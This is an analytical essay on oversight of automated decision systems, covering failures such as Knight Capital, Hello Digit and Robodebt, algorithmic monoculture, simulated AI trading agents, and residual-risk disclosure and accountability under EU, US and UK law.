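The failure at Knight Capital, a large American stock trading firm, lasted 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed it in an order of October 2013. Before trading opened on 1 August 2012, Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a switch that had once started an old, abandoned program, and the eighth server still contained that program. Years earlier, engineers had moved the function that signalled to the program that an order was complete, so when the market opened, the program kept sending orders.

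While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight's software made about 4 million trades, nearly 1,500 a second, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access. The fine was less than 3% of the loss, so it can't have given Knight much more reason to be careful.

No human could have reviewed those trades one by one. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. Over the 45 minutes, the firm built up positions worth about $6.65 billion, an average of roughly $2.5 million a second. At that pace, a connected limit would have stopped the program in about a second.

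Staff could also watch the firm's positions on a screen. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails mentioning the error, but the firm had not designed these emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once the losses began, engineers suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made the old program run on those too. They would have done better to block all orders before looking for the cause.

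### Warnings that came in every day

Hello Digit's app moved small amounts from customers' current accounts into savings, using an algorithm to judge how much each person could spare. The company promised that the app would never cause an overdraft, but the CFPB found in 2022 that it often did. The company knew about the overdrafts. Vixio's *Hello Digit, Goodbye Savings* reports that it received daily complaints, estimated that 1–2% of its users had overdrafts because of the service, and received nearly 70,000 refund requests from 2017 onwards.

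Hello Digit had promised to refund any overdraft fees it caused, so its record is a small test of the view that institutions should pay for the risk that remains. Until at least mid-2020, it refunded no customer more than twice, which left the people its algorithm harmed most often with the least protection. According to the CFPB's *Hello Digit, LLC*, the company had to pay at least $68,145 to customers whose requests it had refused, plus a $2.7 million penalty. At about $35 a fee, which was typical of American banks, $68,145 covers fewer than 2,000 overdrafts. If the company refused roughly that many valid requests, it had been paying most of them while letting the algorithm cause more overdrafts, perhaps because refunds were cheaper than fixing it.

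The company could have left more money in each account, or sent a message the day before a transfer so that the customer could cancel it. A customer who knows her rent is due tomorrow has information the algorithm lacks, and she can check the transfer in seconds at no cost to the company. This kind of case review grows with the number of customers. The messages would have made the app less convenient, but the company could have limited them to larger transfers or low balances.

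Robodebt's fault was in the rule itself. Australian welfare payments depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office recorded yearly totals. The scheme divided the yearly total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and was then unemployed for six months would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year. If she had truthfully reported no income while claiming benefits, the software would flag her as overpaid. People flagged this way had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

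Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and wrongly demanded about A$1.76 billion from more than 430,000 people. A royal commission found in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that its method of averaging income didn't fit the law. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaged income could not prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, but it kept using the method on everyone else. It didn't concede that the method was unlawful until November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, who had received one of the demands.

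Appeals therefore helped only the few people who won them. The government could have stopped the scheme more than two years earlier if it had treated Carney's first ruling as a warning about the whole scheme. It could also have compared averaged incomes with payslips for a few hundred people before sending any letters.

### The five failures compared

| Failure | Fault | Duration | Harm | Who found it | Check in place | Affordable check |
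|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | Legal fees overstated in a formula | About 8 years | About 3,200 accounts; $77.2m paid to borrowers | Staff, in 2013 | Internal review and a failed correction | Redo a few dozen refusals from the rules |
| Equifax | Test code on a live server | 3 weeks | About 12% of scores possibly wrong | Probably Equifax | Unclear | Rescore 24 known files every morning |
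| Hello Digit | Savings transfers too large | Several years | Nearly 70,000 refund requests | Customers | Complaints and a refund promise | Ask before risky transfers |
| Knight Capital | Old program on one of eight servers | 45 minutes | Over $460m lost | Staff, after trading began | A screen and an unconnected limit | Connect the limit to an automatic stop |
| Robodebt | Yearly income spread evenly | About 4 years | Over 430,000 people; A$1.76bn in demands | Lawyers, recipients and a tribunal | Disputes and appeals | Compare estimates with payslips |

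Affordable checks could have caught all five failures. This weakens the argument that some failures are beyond human oversight, at least as an explanation of the failures so far. Equifax and Knight were the only cases in which an ordinary case reviewer could have done nothing, and in both an inexpensive test or limit would have been enough.

The checks in the table are general enough that a competent tester would use them without knowing which fault to expect. The tester would redo a sample of calculations, rescore known files after an update and connect a trading limit to a stop. The one-line rule about legal fees relies more on hindsight, because an engineer would probably write it only after thinking of that particular mistake.

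The cases support system-level oversight more than case review, though less strongly than the table might suggest. In four of the five, people inside the institution had a warning before the failure ended. Wells Fargo's staff found the fault but misjudged it, Hello Digit counted its complaints, Knight had the emails, and the Australian government had legal advice. Better monitoring would not have been enough, because these institutions failed to act properly on the warnings they had. They also needed someone with the authority to stop the system, and an obligation to search for everyone affected once a fault was confirmed.

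### When many institutions share a model

The wrong Equifax scores affected every lender that used them at the same time. A lender that monitored only its own totals might have missed the error, because scores that were too high and too low could cancel out in its approval rate. It would have had a better chance of catching the error by comparing Equifax's scores with another bureau's. American mortgage lenders can do this easily because they usually buy scores from all three bureaus.

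Sharing an algorithm can also do harm when the algorithm works as intended, even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, using a model of employers who choose from the same pool of candidates.

The same reasoning works for two small lenders that each have money for one loan. There are three applicants, and only one of them, Ana, would repay. The lenders choose one after the other, in random order, and each takes its favourite remaining applicant. Software ranks Ana first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. Loan officers are slightly worse and rank her first 50% of the time, second 30% and third 20%, but officers at different lenders make their mistakes independently. (The numbers are invented.)

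If both lenders use the software, they rank the applicants identically, so Ana gets a loan if the software ranks her first or second, which happens 80% of the time. If both use officers, the first lender to choose picks her 50% of the time. If it picks someone else, the second lender's officer picks her if he ranked her first (a 50% chance) or second behind the applicant already taken (half of 30%, or 15%). That gives him a 65% chance of picking her, so her overall chance of a loan is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.65, or 82.5%. The officers are individually less accurate than the software, but they do better together because one can correct the other's mistake.

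Each lender still has a reason to switch to the software. The table shows the chance that a lender makes the loan to Ana, averaged over going first and going second:

| This lender uses | Other lender uses officers | Other lender uses software |
|---|---|---|
| Officers | 41.25% | 38% |
| Software | 47.5% | 40% |

Each lender does better with the software whatever the other does, so both adopt it and end up at 40% each, when they could have had 41.25%. No manager at either lender would find anything wrong, because the software is more accurate than the lender's own officers.

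The effect is small in this example, and real banks rarely have money for only one loan. If a bank can lend to everyone it trusts, the more important harm is that the same good applicant gets refused everywhere. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) proposes measuring this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If three banks each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants and their mistakes are independent, all three would refuse 0.1% of them. If the real share were 2%, the ratio would be 20.

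In experiments with standard fairness datasets, training several models on the same data reliably raised this ratio. Results for models adapted from the same large pre-trained model were mixed and depended on how the researchers adapted them. So two banks that buy from different suppliers may still refuse the same people if both suppliers trained their models on the same credit records. No single bank can calculate the ratio, because it doesn't know whom the others refused. Only an outside body that can link applications across banks, such as a regulator, could do so.

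### Simulated markets of AI agents

Trading adds another danger because one firm's orders change the prices that other firms' software responds to. Nobody has yet recorded a crash caused by AI agents, so the evidence comes from simulations.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated a classic laboratory experiment on herding, using language models as the participants. Each participant receives a private hint about an asset's value, sees what earlier participants did, and decides whether to trade. The models relied on their own hints more than people do and copied the crowd less, which is somewhat reassuring. But when the researchers explicitly guided the models to maximise profit, they could be led to follow the crowd when doing so was rational.

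Alejandro Lopez-Lira (2025) built a fuller market in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, with an order book, dividends and agents instructed to follow different strategies. The agents kept to their instructions, and the market produced bubbles as well as sensible prices. Lopez-Lira warns that similar prompts could make many agents behave alike. If many firms wrote nearly the same prompt, their agents would probably trade in the same direction even without watching one another.

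This is why the result on herding is only partly reassuring. In the laboratory each model had its own hint, whereas real agents built on the same model and reading the same news would effectively share one. If *N* agents each buy or sell one unit, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two agents' choices, the standard deviation of their combined order is:

√(*N*(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*))

If 100 agents each trade one unit independently, the typical imbalance between buying and selling is 10 units. With a correlation of 0.3 between their trades, it is about 55. Each agent still looks normal to the firm that runs it, but the market typically has to absorb an imbalance more than five times as large.

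The Bank of England's Project Logos studies this kind of herding in simulated markets, but Breeden gave no results when she described the experiments in June 2026. She raised the idea of writing public policy aims into the agents' objectives, so that an agent might, for example, trade less aggressively in a stressed market. A firm whose agent held back while its competitors sold could lose money, so such a rule would probably have to apply to everyone.

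Reid and colleagues make a similar point about control in general. They distinguish agents that one organisation governs, agents from several organisations that share a set of rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no common authority. Each organisation can control less at each step. Agents trading on a stock exchange belong in the middle group, and the exchange can halt trading for everyone. A shopping agent that deals with unknown sellers online may have no equivalent safeguard.

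### Failures missing from the record

The table can include only failures that somebody noticed, because an unnoticed fault leads to no order, filing or inquiry, however common it is. The finding that all five failures were reachable by human oversight is therefore much less informative than it looks.

Suppose that affordable checks can reach only half of all serious failures, and that institutions eventually discover 60% of the reachable ones but only 2% of the others. Of every 1,000 failures, 300 reachable ones and 10 unreachable ones would become public, so about 97% of known failures would be reachable. The chance that five known cases were all reachable would be about 85%. If 90% of failures were reachable instead, the chance would be about 98%. Finding that all five known cases were reachable is therefore only weak evidence that unreachable failures are rare.

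Regulators' orders may make the bias worse. The CFPB and the SEC had to show that a company broke the law, which is easier when the company ignored a complaint or skipped an obvious test. A bank that did everything reasonable and still harmed its customers is less likely to be the subject of a published order.

The cases are still good evidence against an institution that blames its failure on scale. If a lender claims that nobody could have caught a fault, these cases give good reason to ask whether anyone redid a sample of the calculations or read the complaints. But the cases don't show that such checks would catch everything. Even after Wells Fargo knew about its failure, its first count of the victims was too low.

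Institutions can estimate some of what they are missing with a method biologists use to count animals. A bank has two teams look for faults in the same system without talking to each other. If the first finds 20 faults and the second finds 15, with 6 on both lists, the second team has found 30% of the first team's faults. If it is equally good at finding all faults, its 15 are about 30% of the total, so there are about 50. The teams have found 29 different faults, which leaves about 21 that neither has found.

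The estimate depends on the teams missing faults independently. If both use the same tools and look in the same places, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. The estimate also leaves out any kind of fault that neither team can recognise. The bank should therefore treat it as a minimum and choose teams that work as differently as possible, such as engineers who test the code and complaints staff who start from what customers report.

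## What institutions should disclose about the risk that remains

A bank that estimates it has 21 undiscovered faults has to decide whom to tell. Disclosing the estimate could lead its board to pay for more testing, its supervisor to compare it with other banks, its investors to sell their shares, and a customer who suspects a mistake to appeal. A statement such as "our automated systems may contain errors" helps none of them because it is true of every bank.

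### A model statement

Suppose a lender received 500,000 loan applications last year, or 2,000 on each working day. An honest statement of its residual risk could be quite short (all the figures are invented):

> Software decided 400,000 of last year's 500,000 applications and refused 120,000 of them. Nobody read those refusals unless the applicant appealed. Loan officers decided the other 100,000 applications. Auditors picked 1,000 automatic refusals at random and asked the applicants for documents. Of the 900 who replied, 72 (8%) would have got a loan if the lender had held correct information. Allowing for chance, the rate among people like them is probably between 6% and 10%. The 100 who did not reply may differ. The lender also planted errors in its loan officers' cases, and the officers caught 95 of 100 misspelled names but only 25 of 100 mixed-up credit files. No check shows how many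 of the people refused would have repaid, and none would reliably find a small fault in the credit reference agency's scores. There are probably other kinds of failure that nobody at the lender has thought of. The lender will reconsider any refusal that rested on wrong information. It does not pay for other losses, such as a house purchase that falls through, so applicants bear those unless the law gives them a claim. If refusals pass 662 in a day, or an audit finds an error rate above 10%, automatic refusals stop and loan officers take over.

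The 8% counts only errors of fact. It leaves out applicants whose records were correct but whom the model wrongly judged too risky.

Readers of the statement can work out that 8% of the 120,000 automatic refusals, or 9,600, were wrong. A five-minute review of every automatic refusal would cost £1.90 per case, or £228,000 a year. If reviewers caught only a quarter of the errors, they would correct 2,400 decisions at £95 per correction. The lender might have good reasons not to review every refusal, but it would have to give them.

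### What a board needs

Directors need the figures most because they can change the system. The OCC's November framework for examiners suggests what a bank's internal reports on AI may cover. Morrison Foerster lists these topics as incidents, exceptions to controls, remediation payments to customers, and concentrations such as heavy reliance on one supplier.

A board could receive all of this and still not know the error rate, because incidents include only the errors that somebody noticed. Hello Digit's directors could have read a monthly count of overdraft complaints without learning how many customers had overdrafts and never complained. The OCC says it isn't asking banks to add up their AI risk across the business, so a board that wants a total will have to request it.

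Boards don't always act on what they learn. Wells Fargo promised its regulator better testing in 2011 and still hadn't delivered it four years later. Directors can set a risk limit before the audit at which the system must be stopped, which is harder to ignore than a promise. If they set the limit after seeing the results, they can choose one that allows whatever risk the auditors found.

The audited error rate that triggers a stop has to allow for chance. Suppose the directors can't tolerate an error rate of 12%. If they set the limit at 12% and the true rate is exactly that, an audit of 900 cases will find a rate below the limit about half the time. If they set it at 10%, the audit would miss a true rate of 12% only about 3% of the time, but a lender with a true rate of 9% would sometimes have to stop unnecessarily.

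### What the AI Act requires for authorities and users

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a judgement of residual risk, although its duties for credit scoring don't begin until December 2027. Article 9, in the current text on the European Commission's website, requires the developer of a high-risk system to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The developer must then reduce them until the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, "is judged to be acceptable".

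The overall judgement matters because small risks add up. Ten faults that each harm 1 applicant in 10,000 might each look acceptable on its own, but together they would harm about 1 in 1,000, or 500 people a year at this lender.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, or set a numerical limit. For credit scoring, the developer normally assesses its own compliance, so it makes the first judgement, though an authority may later disagree. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the Commission's original version of the test unworkable. It recommended that lawmakers add reasonableness and a cost-benefit comparison, with more guidance from regulators and more say for the people affected. The final text mentions reasonableness mainly to limit Article 9 to risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design or by giving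 users technical information.

Because of that limit, the text of Article 9 supports two readings of the risk that remains. A developer that can do nothing reasonable about a particular failure could argue that the article doesn't cover it, and so no one needs to judge whether it is acceptable. A regulator would probably reply that the duty to judge the *overall* residual risk makes little sense if it leaves out the failures that are hardest to address.

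Article 9 is stronger on testing because it requires developers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand, just as a board sets a stop level in advance.

Developers must also pass information on to the institutions that use their systems. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for use to cover the system's accuracy and how the developer measured it, foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it, the measures for human oversight and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups. If UK law required the same, it would be a real improvement for the many British firms that depend on suppliers' general assurances. A bank would still have to test the figures on its own customers, who may differ from the people in the supplier's data.

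Article 27 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires institutions to make their own assessment before first using an AI system to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who it is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm, and how people will oversee it. They must also plan what to do if the harm happens, and send the results of the assessment to the authority. A recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya gives complaint handling and redress as examples of such plans.

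A lender could complete this assessment without measuring anything. It has to describe its human oversight, so it could truthfully write that trained loan officers review borderline cases. The article doesn't require it to add that the officers catch a quarter of mixed-up files.

Supervisors could ask lenders what share of planted errors their reviewers catch, and they are better placed than anyone else to interpret the answers. If nine lenders reported catch rates between 50% and 70% and a tenth reported 98%, the tenth might have excellent reviewers or might have planted errors that were too easy to spot. The supervisor could find out by giving all ten the same set of planted cases. It could also see if seven of them bought their scores from one supplier, which none of the seven could learn from its own records.

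### What investors learn

Listed companies in the United States must describe the main risks to their business in their annual reports. The rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as revised in 2020, discourage listing risks that could apply to any company. A 1995 law gives companies a further reason to be specific, because it protects them from some lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong if they attached "meaningful" cautions.

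Companies also risk misleading investors if they describe something as a possibility after it has happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, partly because it had kept referring investors to general warnings about security problems after finding one in its Google+ social network. A lender that knows its software has wrongly refused thousands of people would take a legal risk by writing that its models "could" make mistakes.

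*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 American companies. The share that mentioned AI risks rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024, but many of the warnings were generic or gave little detail about what the company was doing. The number of companies that mention AI risk is therefore a poor measure of how much investors know.

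Investors seem to use specific information when they get it. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) found that when companies' risk sections named particular people, places, organisations, dates and amounts more often, share prices reacted more strongly to the reports and analysts were better able to judge how risky the companies were. The study covers risks in general, not AI, and companies that write specifically may differ in other ways. But it gives some reason to think people would read the model statement.

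Regulators have mostly punished false claims about AI, which are easier to prove than vague ones. In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000. One of them, Delphia, had claimed to use its clients' data in AI models that it didn't have. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto, a restaurant technology company, had misled investors by claiming that its AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders, when most orders needed human help. Both companies overstated what their software did, but a bank could mislead investors just as much by overstating what its human reviewers did.

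Even perfect disclosure to investors would leave out most of the harm in the lender's case. If each wrong refusal costs the lender £800 in profit and the applicant £5,000, 9,600 of them cost shareholders £7.7 million and applicants £48 million. Securities law is concerned with the shareholders' loss. The applicants' loss matters to shareholders only if the lender may have to pay it.

Institutions may also tell investors about errors before they tell the people affected. Wells Fargo told investors about its mistaken mortgage refusals the month before it wrote to Ethan Ryder, one of the borrowers it had refused.

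### What refused applicants can find out

Customers' rights to information mostly cover decisions made about them. American lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, and the CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) explains that these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Telling an applicant that her score was too low isn't enough.

The CFPB issued two circulars about how this duty applies to AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022) concluded that lenders must comply even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify their own reasons. Circular 2023-03 warned lenders against ticking a reason on the standard form if it wasn't the real one. The bureau withdrew both in May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. It said the withdrawals were "not necessarily final", according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB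 Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025).

As of December 2026, lenders must still give every refused applicant accurate reasons, because the duty comes from a statute and from Regulation B, but they have less official help in working out what that means for a complex model. The CFPB has cut back other parts of the regulation, and two community organisations sued over the changes in October 2026. Rouzer (2026) reports the lawsuit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, written for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the organisations. The bureau's November 2025 proposal covered indirect discrimination, discouraging people from applying, and special lending programmes, but did not change the notices that give applicants the reasons for refusal.

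These notices can be very useful. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the lender must also name the company that supplied it, as PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes. The woman with the mixed-up file would learn that she was refused because of unpaid debts, and she would know which agency had reported them. She could then get a free copy of the report and see that the debts belonged to someone else.

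Newer credit models make it harder for lenders to write good reasons for a refusal. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) describes models that turn a year of bank transactions into measures such as how much an applicant's income fluctuates. These can help people with little credit history. But a self-employed applicant refused for "income variability" may not be able to tell whether the lender misread her account or read it correctly and drew the wrong conclusion.

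In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered how much explanation of an automated decision is enough. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her a poor credit risk. The credit bureau told her only that it had given certain social and demographic facts equal weight. According to the Austrian court, the information she received even suggested that her credit was good.

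An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the bureau to disclose the formula, the value it had given to each fact about her, and a year's worth of other people's scores so that she could check the result. The Court of Justice instead held that she had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the bureau had used her data, but that a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand them.

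The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. A lender that automatically refuses applicants above a 15% chance of default and approves those below 9% could write: "We put your chance of default at 16%. Without the two missed payments in your credit file, it would have been 8%, and we would have approved the loan." An applicant who had never missed a payment would know that something was wrong.

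The court also ruled that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law normally let companies withhold such information, and the judges ruled that this blanket exception is not allowed.

Colorado will give customers somewhat similar rights from 1 January 2027 under a law that Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) describes as narrower than the one it replaced. Companies will have to tell people beforehand that they use automation in important decisions, and explain a bad outcome within 30 days (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect*, 2026). People may correct wrong data, but may ask for human review only where it is "commercially reasonable" (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*).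 The final rules expressly include loan servicing (PYMNTS, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026), so they would probably cover a refused loan modification like Ryder's.

None of these laws requires a lender to tell applicants how often its decisions are wrong. An explanation of a refusal helps an applicant who already doubts it, but an error rate, such as "about 8 in 100 of these refusals rest on wrong information", might give an applicant a reason to doubt the refusal.

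### Whether customers would use the figures

If the lender put its model statement in its terms and conditions, almost nobody would see it, because most people ignore long documents. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) followed the browsing of about 48,000 households that visited online software shops and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement.

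A short notice at the right moment does a little better. Since 2010, American credit card statements have had to show how much a customer must pay each month to clear the debt in three years. *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2015) found that this led less than 1% of account holders to start paying that amount and did not change payments overall. The same law's limits on card fees saved customers an estimated $11.9 billion a year. When a regulator can ban a harmful practice, a ban is likely to help customers far more than a warning.

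Disclosure can also embarrass companies into improving, even if few customers read it. The standard example used to be Los Angeles, where restaurants have had to display hygiene grades since 1998, but Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) showed that the evidence didn't hold up. An early study had found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20% after the grades came in. However, a huge salmonella outbreak had hit southern California just beforehand, and admissions also fell afterwards in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading.

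Companies may not publish the figures if they can decide for themselves whether the rule applies to them. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to post the results of a bias audit. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The others weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially help or replace human decisions, and employers decide whether theirs do. Similarly, if lenders had to publish error rates only for "automated" decisions, a lender whose clerks confirmed each decision could argue that the rule didn't apply.

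Publishing an error rate would probably change few customers' behaviour directly. The rate would be more useful in the refusal message, beside an appeal button, where the reader has a reason to care and can act on it. Nobody seems to have tested this with credit refusals. A lender could easily do so by adding the rate to a random half of its refusal messages and comparing how many wrongly refused people in each half appealed.

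### Objections to disclosure

Banks often object that disclosure helps fraudsters, and for some details they are clearly right. A thief who knows a payment agent's limit can stay just below it. A gang that knew the lender's limit of 662 refusals could submit hundreds of hopeless applications to trigger the stop, then slip fraudulent ones past the overworked loan officers.

Lenders should choose carefully who sees sensitive details, but they needn't keep everything secret. A lender can publish its error rate and the fact that it has a stop level, and give the exact level only to its supervisor. The EU court's treatment of trade secrets follows the same principle. Colorado's law also excludes certain fraud-prevention and anti-money-laundering systems that don't materially influence the decisions it covers.

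Lawyers worry more that disclosure will lead to lawsuits. A lender that admits to 9,600 wrong refusals gives claimants evidence to use against it, while a competitor that never ran an audit has no such figure to disclose. Colorado partly avoids this problem by letting only its attorney general enforce the law, although claimants could still use the disclosures in a case under another law.

If a lender voluntarily tests itself for discrimination and corrects what it finds, American credit law makes the results of some tests privileged, so opponents can't use them in court. But the lender loses the privilege if it voluntarily shares the results with the public or a regulator. The rule therefore encourages lenders to look for problems but keep quiet about them. Lawmakers could protect published audits as well, as long as people the lender wrongly refused could still prove their claims with other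 evidence.

The objection about false precision is partly fair too. The lender's range of 6% to 10% allows only for chance in who was picked and replied, not for the 100 people who never answered. If none of them had a wrong file, the rate in the full sample of 1,000 would be 7.2%, and if all of them did, it would be 17.2%. Neither extreme is likely, but people with chaotic finances may be both harder to reach and more likely to have errors in their files. An uncertain figure is still much more useful than "may contain errors", so the lender should publish it with the number of non-replies, as the model statement does, and try harder next year to reach people who don't reply.

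The most serious objection to disclosure is that it shifts the burden to customers. A lender could tell a refused applicant that 8% of refusals are wrong, and later argue that she should have appealed. There is some evidence that disclosure can also make the discloser behave worse. In experiments by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), advisers who had to reveal a conflict of interest gave more biased advice than those who didn't, and the people they advised failed to allow for the bias. Perhaps the advisers felt that the warning made the bias fair.

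Lawmakers can prevent the legal part of this problem by barring lenders from ever using a published error rate as a defence. A lender would then owe an applicant the same care, and the same amount of any compensation due, whether or not she had read the statement.

### Failures nobody has imagined

A lender can list only the failures it has seen and those its staff can think of. The AI Act partly allows for this limit by requiring developers to identify only known and reasonably foreseeable risks at first, then to evaluate others that emerge once the system is in use.

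A lender can estimate the chance that its next fault will be of a kind it has not seen before. If its log contains 40 faults from the past five years, and ten of them were the only one of their kind, the Good-Turing method estimates that chance at about 10/40, or 25%.

Ten of the 40 faults in the log are each the only one of their kind. Any of these ten would come as a surprise if it hadn't happened yet, because the log would contain no other fault like it. A fault picked at random from the log therefore has a one in four chance of being a surprise, and the next fault has roughly the same chance if it is like a random one from the past.

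The estimate depends on how finely the lender sorts its faults, since almost every fault is unique if the categories are narrow enough. It also assumes that the future resembles the past, so a lender that has just replaced its credit model with an AI agent should expect more new kinds of fault than its old log suggests. The log also leaves out faults that nobody noticed, so it is more accurate for the lender to say that 25% of the faults it finds are new to it than to say that it has found 75% of its faults.

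The lender can also disclose how much damage a failure could do before something stopped it. A company whose payment agent can lose at most £300,000 in three hours can publish that figure without knowing what might go wrong. The lender can publish a similar limit for sudden failures, because loan officers take over once the software has refused 662 people in a day. That limit doesn't protect against a slow fault like the one that refused six extra newcomers a day, and the lender should say so.

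## Who answers when an operator cannot show real oversight

A lender can say publicly that loan officers review its difficult cases, but a customer, a regulator or a court may later ask it to prove that they did. The lender may be unable to if it has the officers' approvals on file but no record of what they read or how long they took.

People who ask "who is responsible?" in a case like this may want to know who is to blame, who must explain what happened, or who must put it right, and the answers often differ. Blame depends on what a person knew and could have done. An explanation has to come from someone with access to the facts, and putting things right takes money and the power to change the decision. A bank can owe a customer compensation even if none of its staff did anything wrong.

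### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines that learn could cause some harms that nobody is responsible for. People normally hold an operator responsible for a machine only if the operator can predict and control what it does. If a machine changes its behaviour as it learns, its maker and operator may both be unable to do that. Matthias thought society would have to either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept the gap in responsibility.

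One reply is that people can answer for the decision to use the machine. Deborah Johnson (2015), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, argues that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on how people choose to assign responsibility, not on how complex the technology is. A bank's directors may be unable to predict which accounts their software will wrongly freeze, but they can know that it will wrongly freeze some. If they can't estimate how many, they know that too, and they can decide not to use the software.

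The reply works well for explanation and compensation, because the directors can owe both without having foreseen the particular mistake. It works less well for blame, because it would be harsh to blame directors who tested the software thoroughly, set sensible limits and still met a fault that nobody could have foreseen. There may then be nobody to blame, as with some road accidents. That is acceptable as long as the customer still gets an explanation and her money.

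A bank that kept no records of its reviews can't excuse their absence by saying that its software was unpredictable, because it could easily have foreseen that someone would ask for them.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also land on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure, even if they had little control. In her account, this protects the technology and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

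One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control panel light led the operators to think it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame still fell on the operators.

A bank that gives a reviewer a minute per case and then disciplines her for missing a fraud is using her to shield itself from blame. A fair test is whether a careful person with the same screen, time and authority would probably have caught the error. If not, the people who designed the job are more responsible than the reviewer. But a reviewer who had half an hour and all the evidence but approved the case without reading it deserves some of the blame.

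### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to specify what real control would require in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They wrote mainly about weapons and self-driving cars, but their two conditions apply to banks as well:

- **Tracking:** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. If a bank means to protect customers' rent payments but its software freezes the whole account, the software fails this condition.
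- **Tracing:** At least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each case. A well-designed fraud system with a knowledgeable head of fraud could meet both, and a system could fail both even if someone hurriedly signs off on every decision. The theory therefore gives some support to system-level oversight.

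Tracing is probably the harder condition for a bank to meet, because knowledge and authority often belong to different people. An engineer may understand the model but have no power to stop it, while the executive who can stop it knows little about it. If the model came from a supplier, perhaps nobody at the bank understands it well. The theory also doesn't specify how much understanding is enough, the question that worries British executives most.

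### Reasonable steps under the UK regime

British law deals with the gap between knowledge and authority by naming the responsible people in advance. Under the Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager of a bank has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in an area the statement covers, regulators can act against the manager personally for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent or stop the breach.

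There is no separate management post for AI. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, expects attention to fall on the chief operations officer, who normally runs the technology, and the chief risk officer. But it thinks a manager in charge of lending or claims could not escape responsibility by pointing to either officer. From earlier enforcement cases, the firm infers that managers should examine the reasons for using a tool, understand what it depends on, have it tested, take care over its approval and monitor its results.

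That may not settle a case in which the manager took these steps and the tool still harmed people. Addleshaw Goddard imagines a manager who approves an AI tool with imperfect safeguards, after good test results and a warning that it will sometimes fail in ways nobody can prevent. Customers get an answer in two days instead of a month, and 95% get the same result as before, but the tool fails badly for the other 5% and causes serious harm. The law firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not "personally culpable", but considers the point arguable under the present rules.

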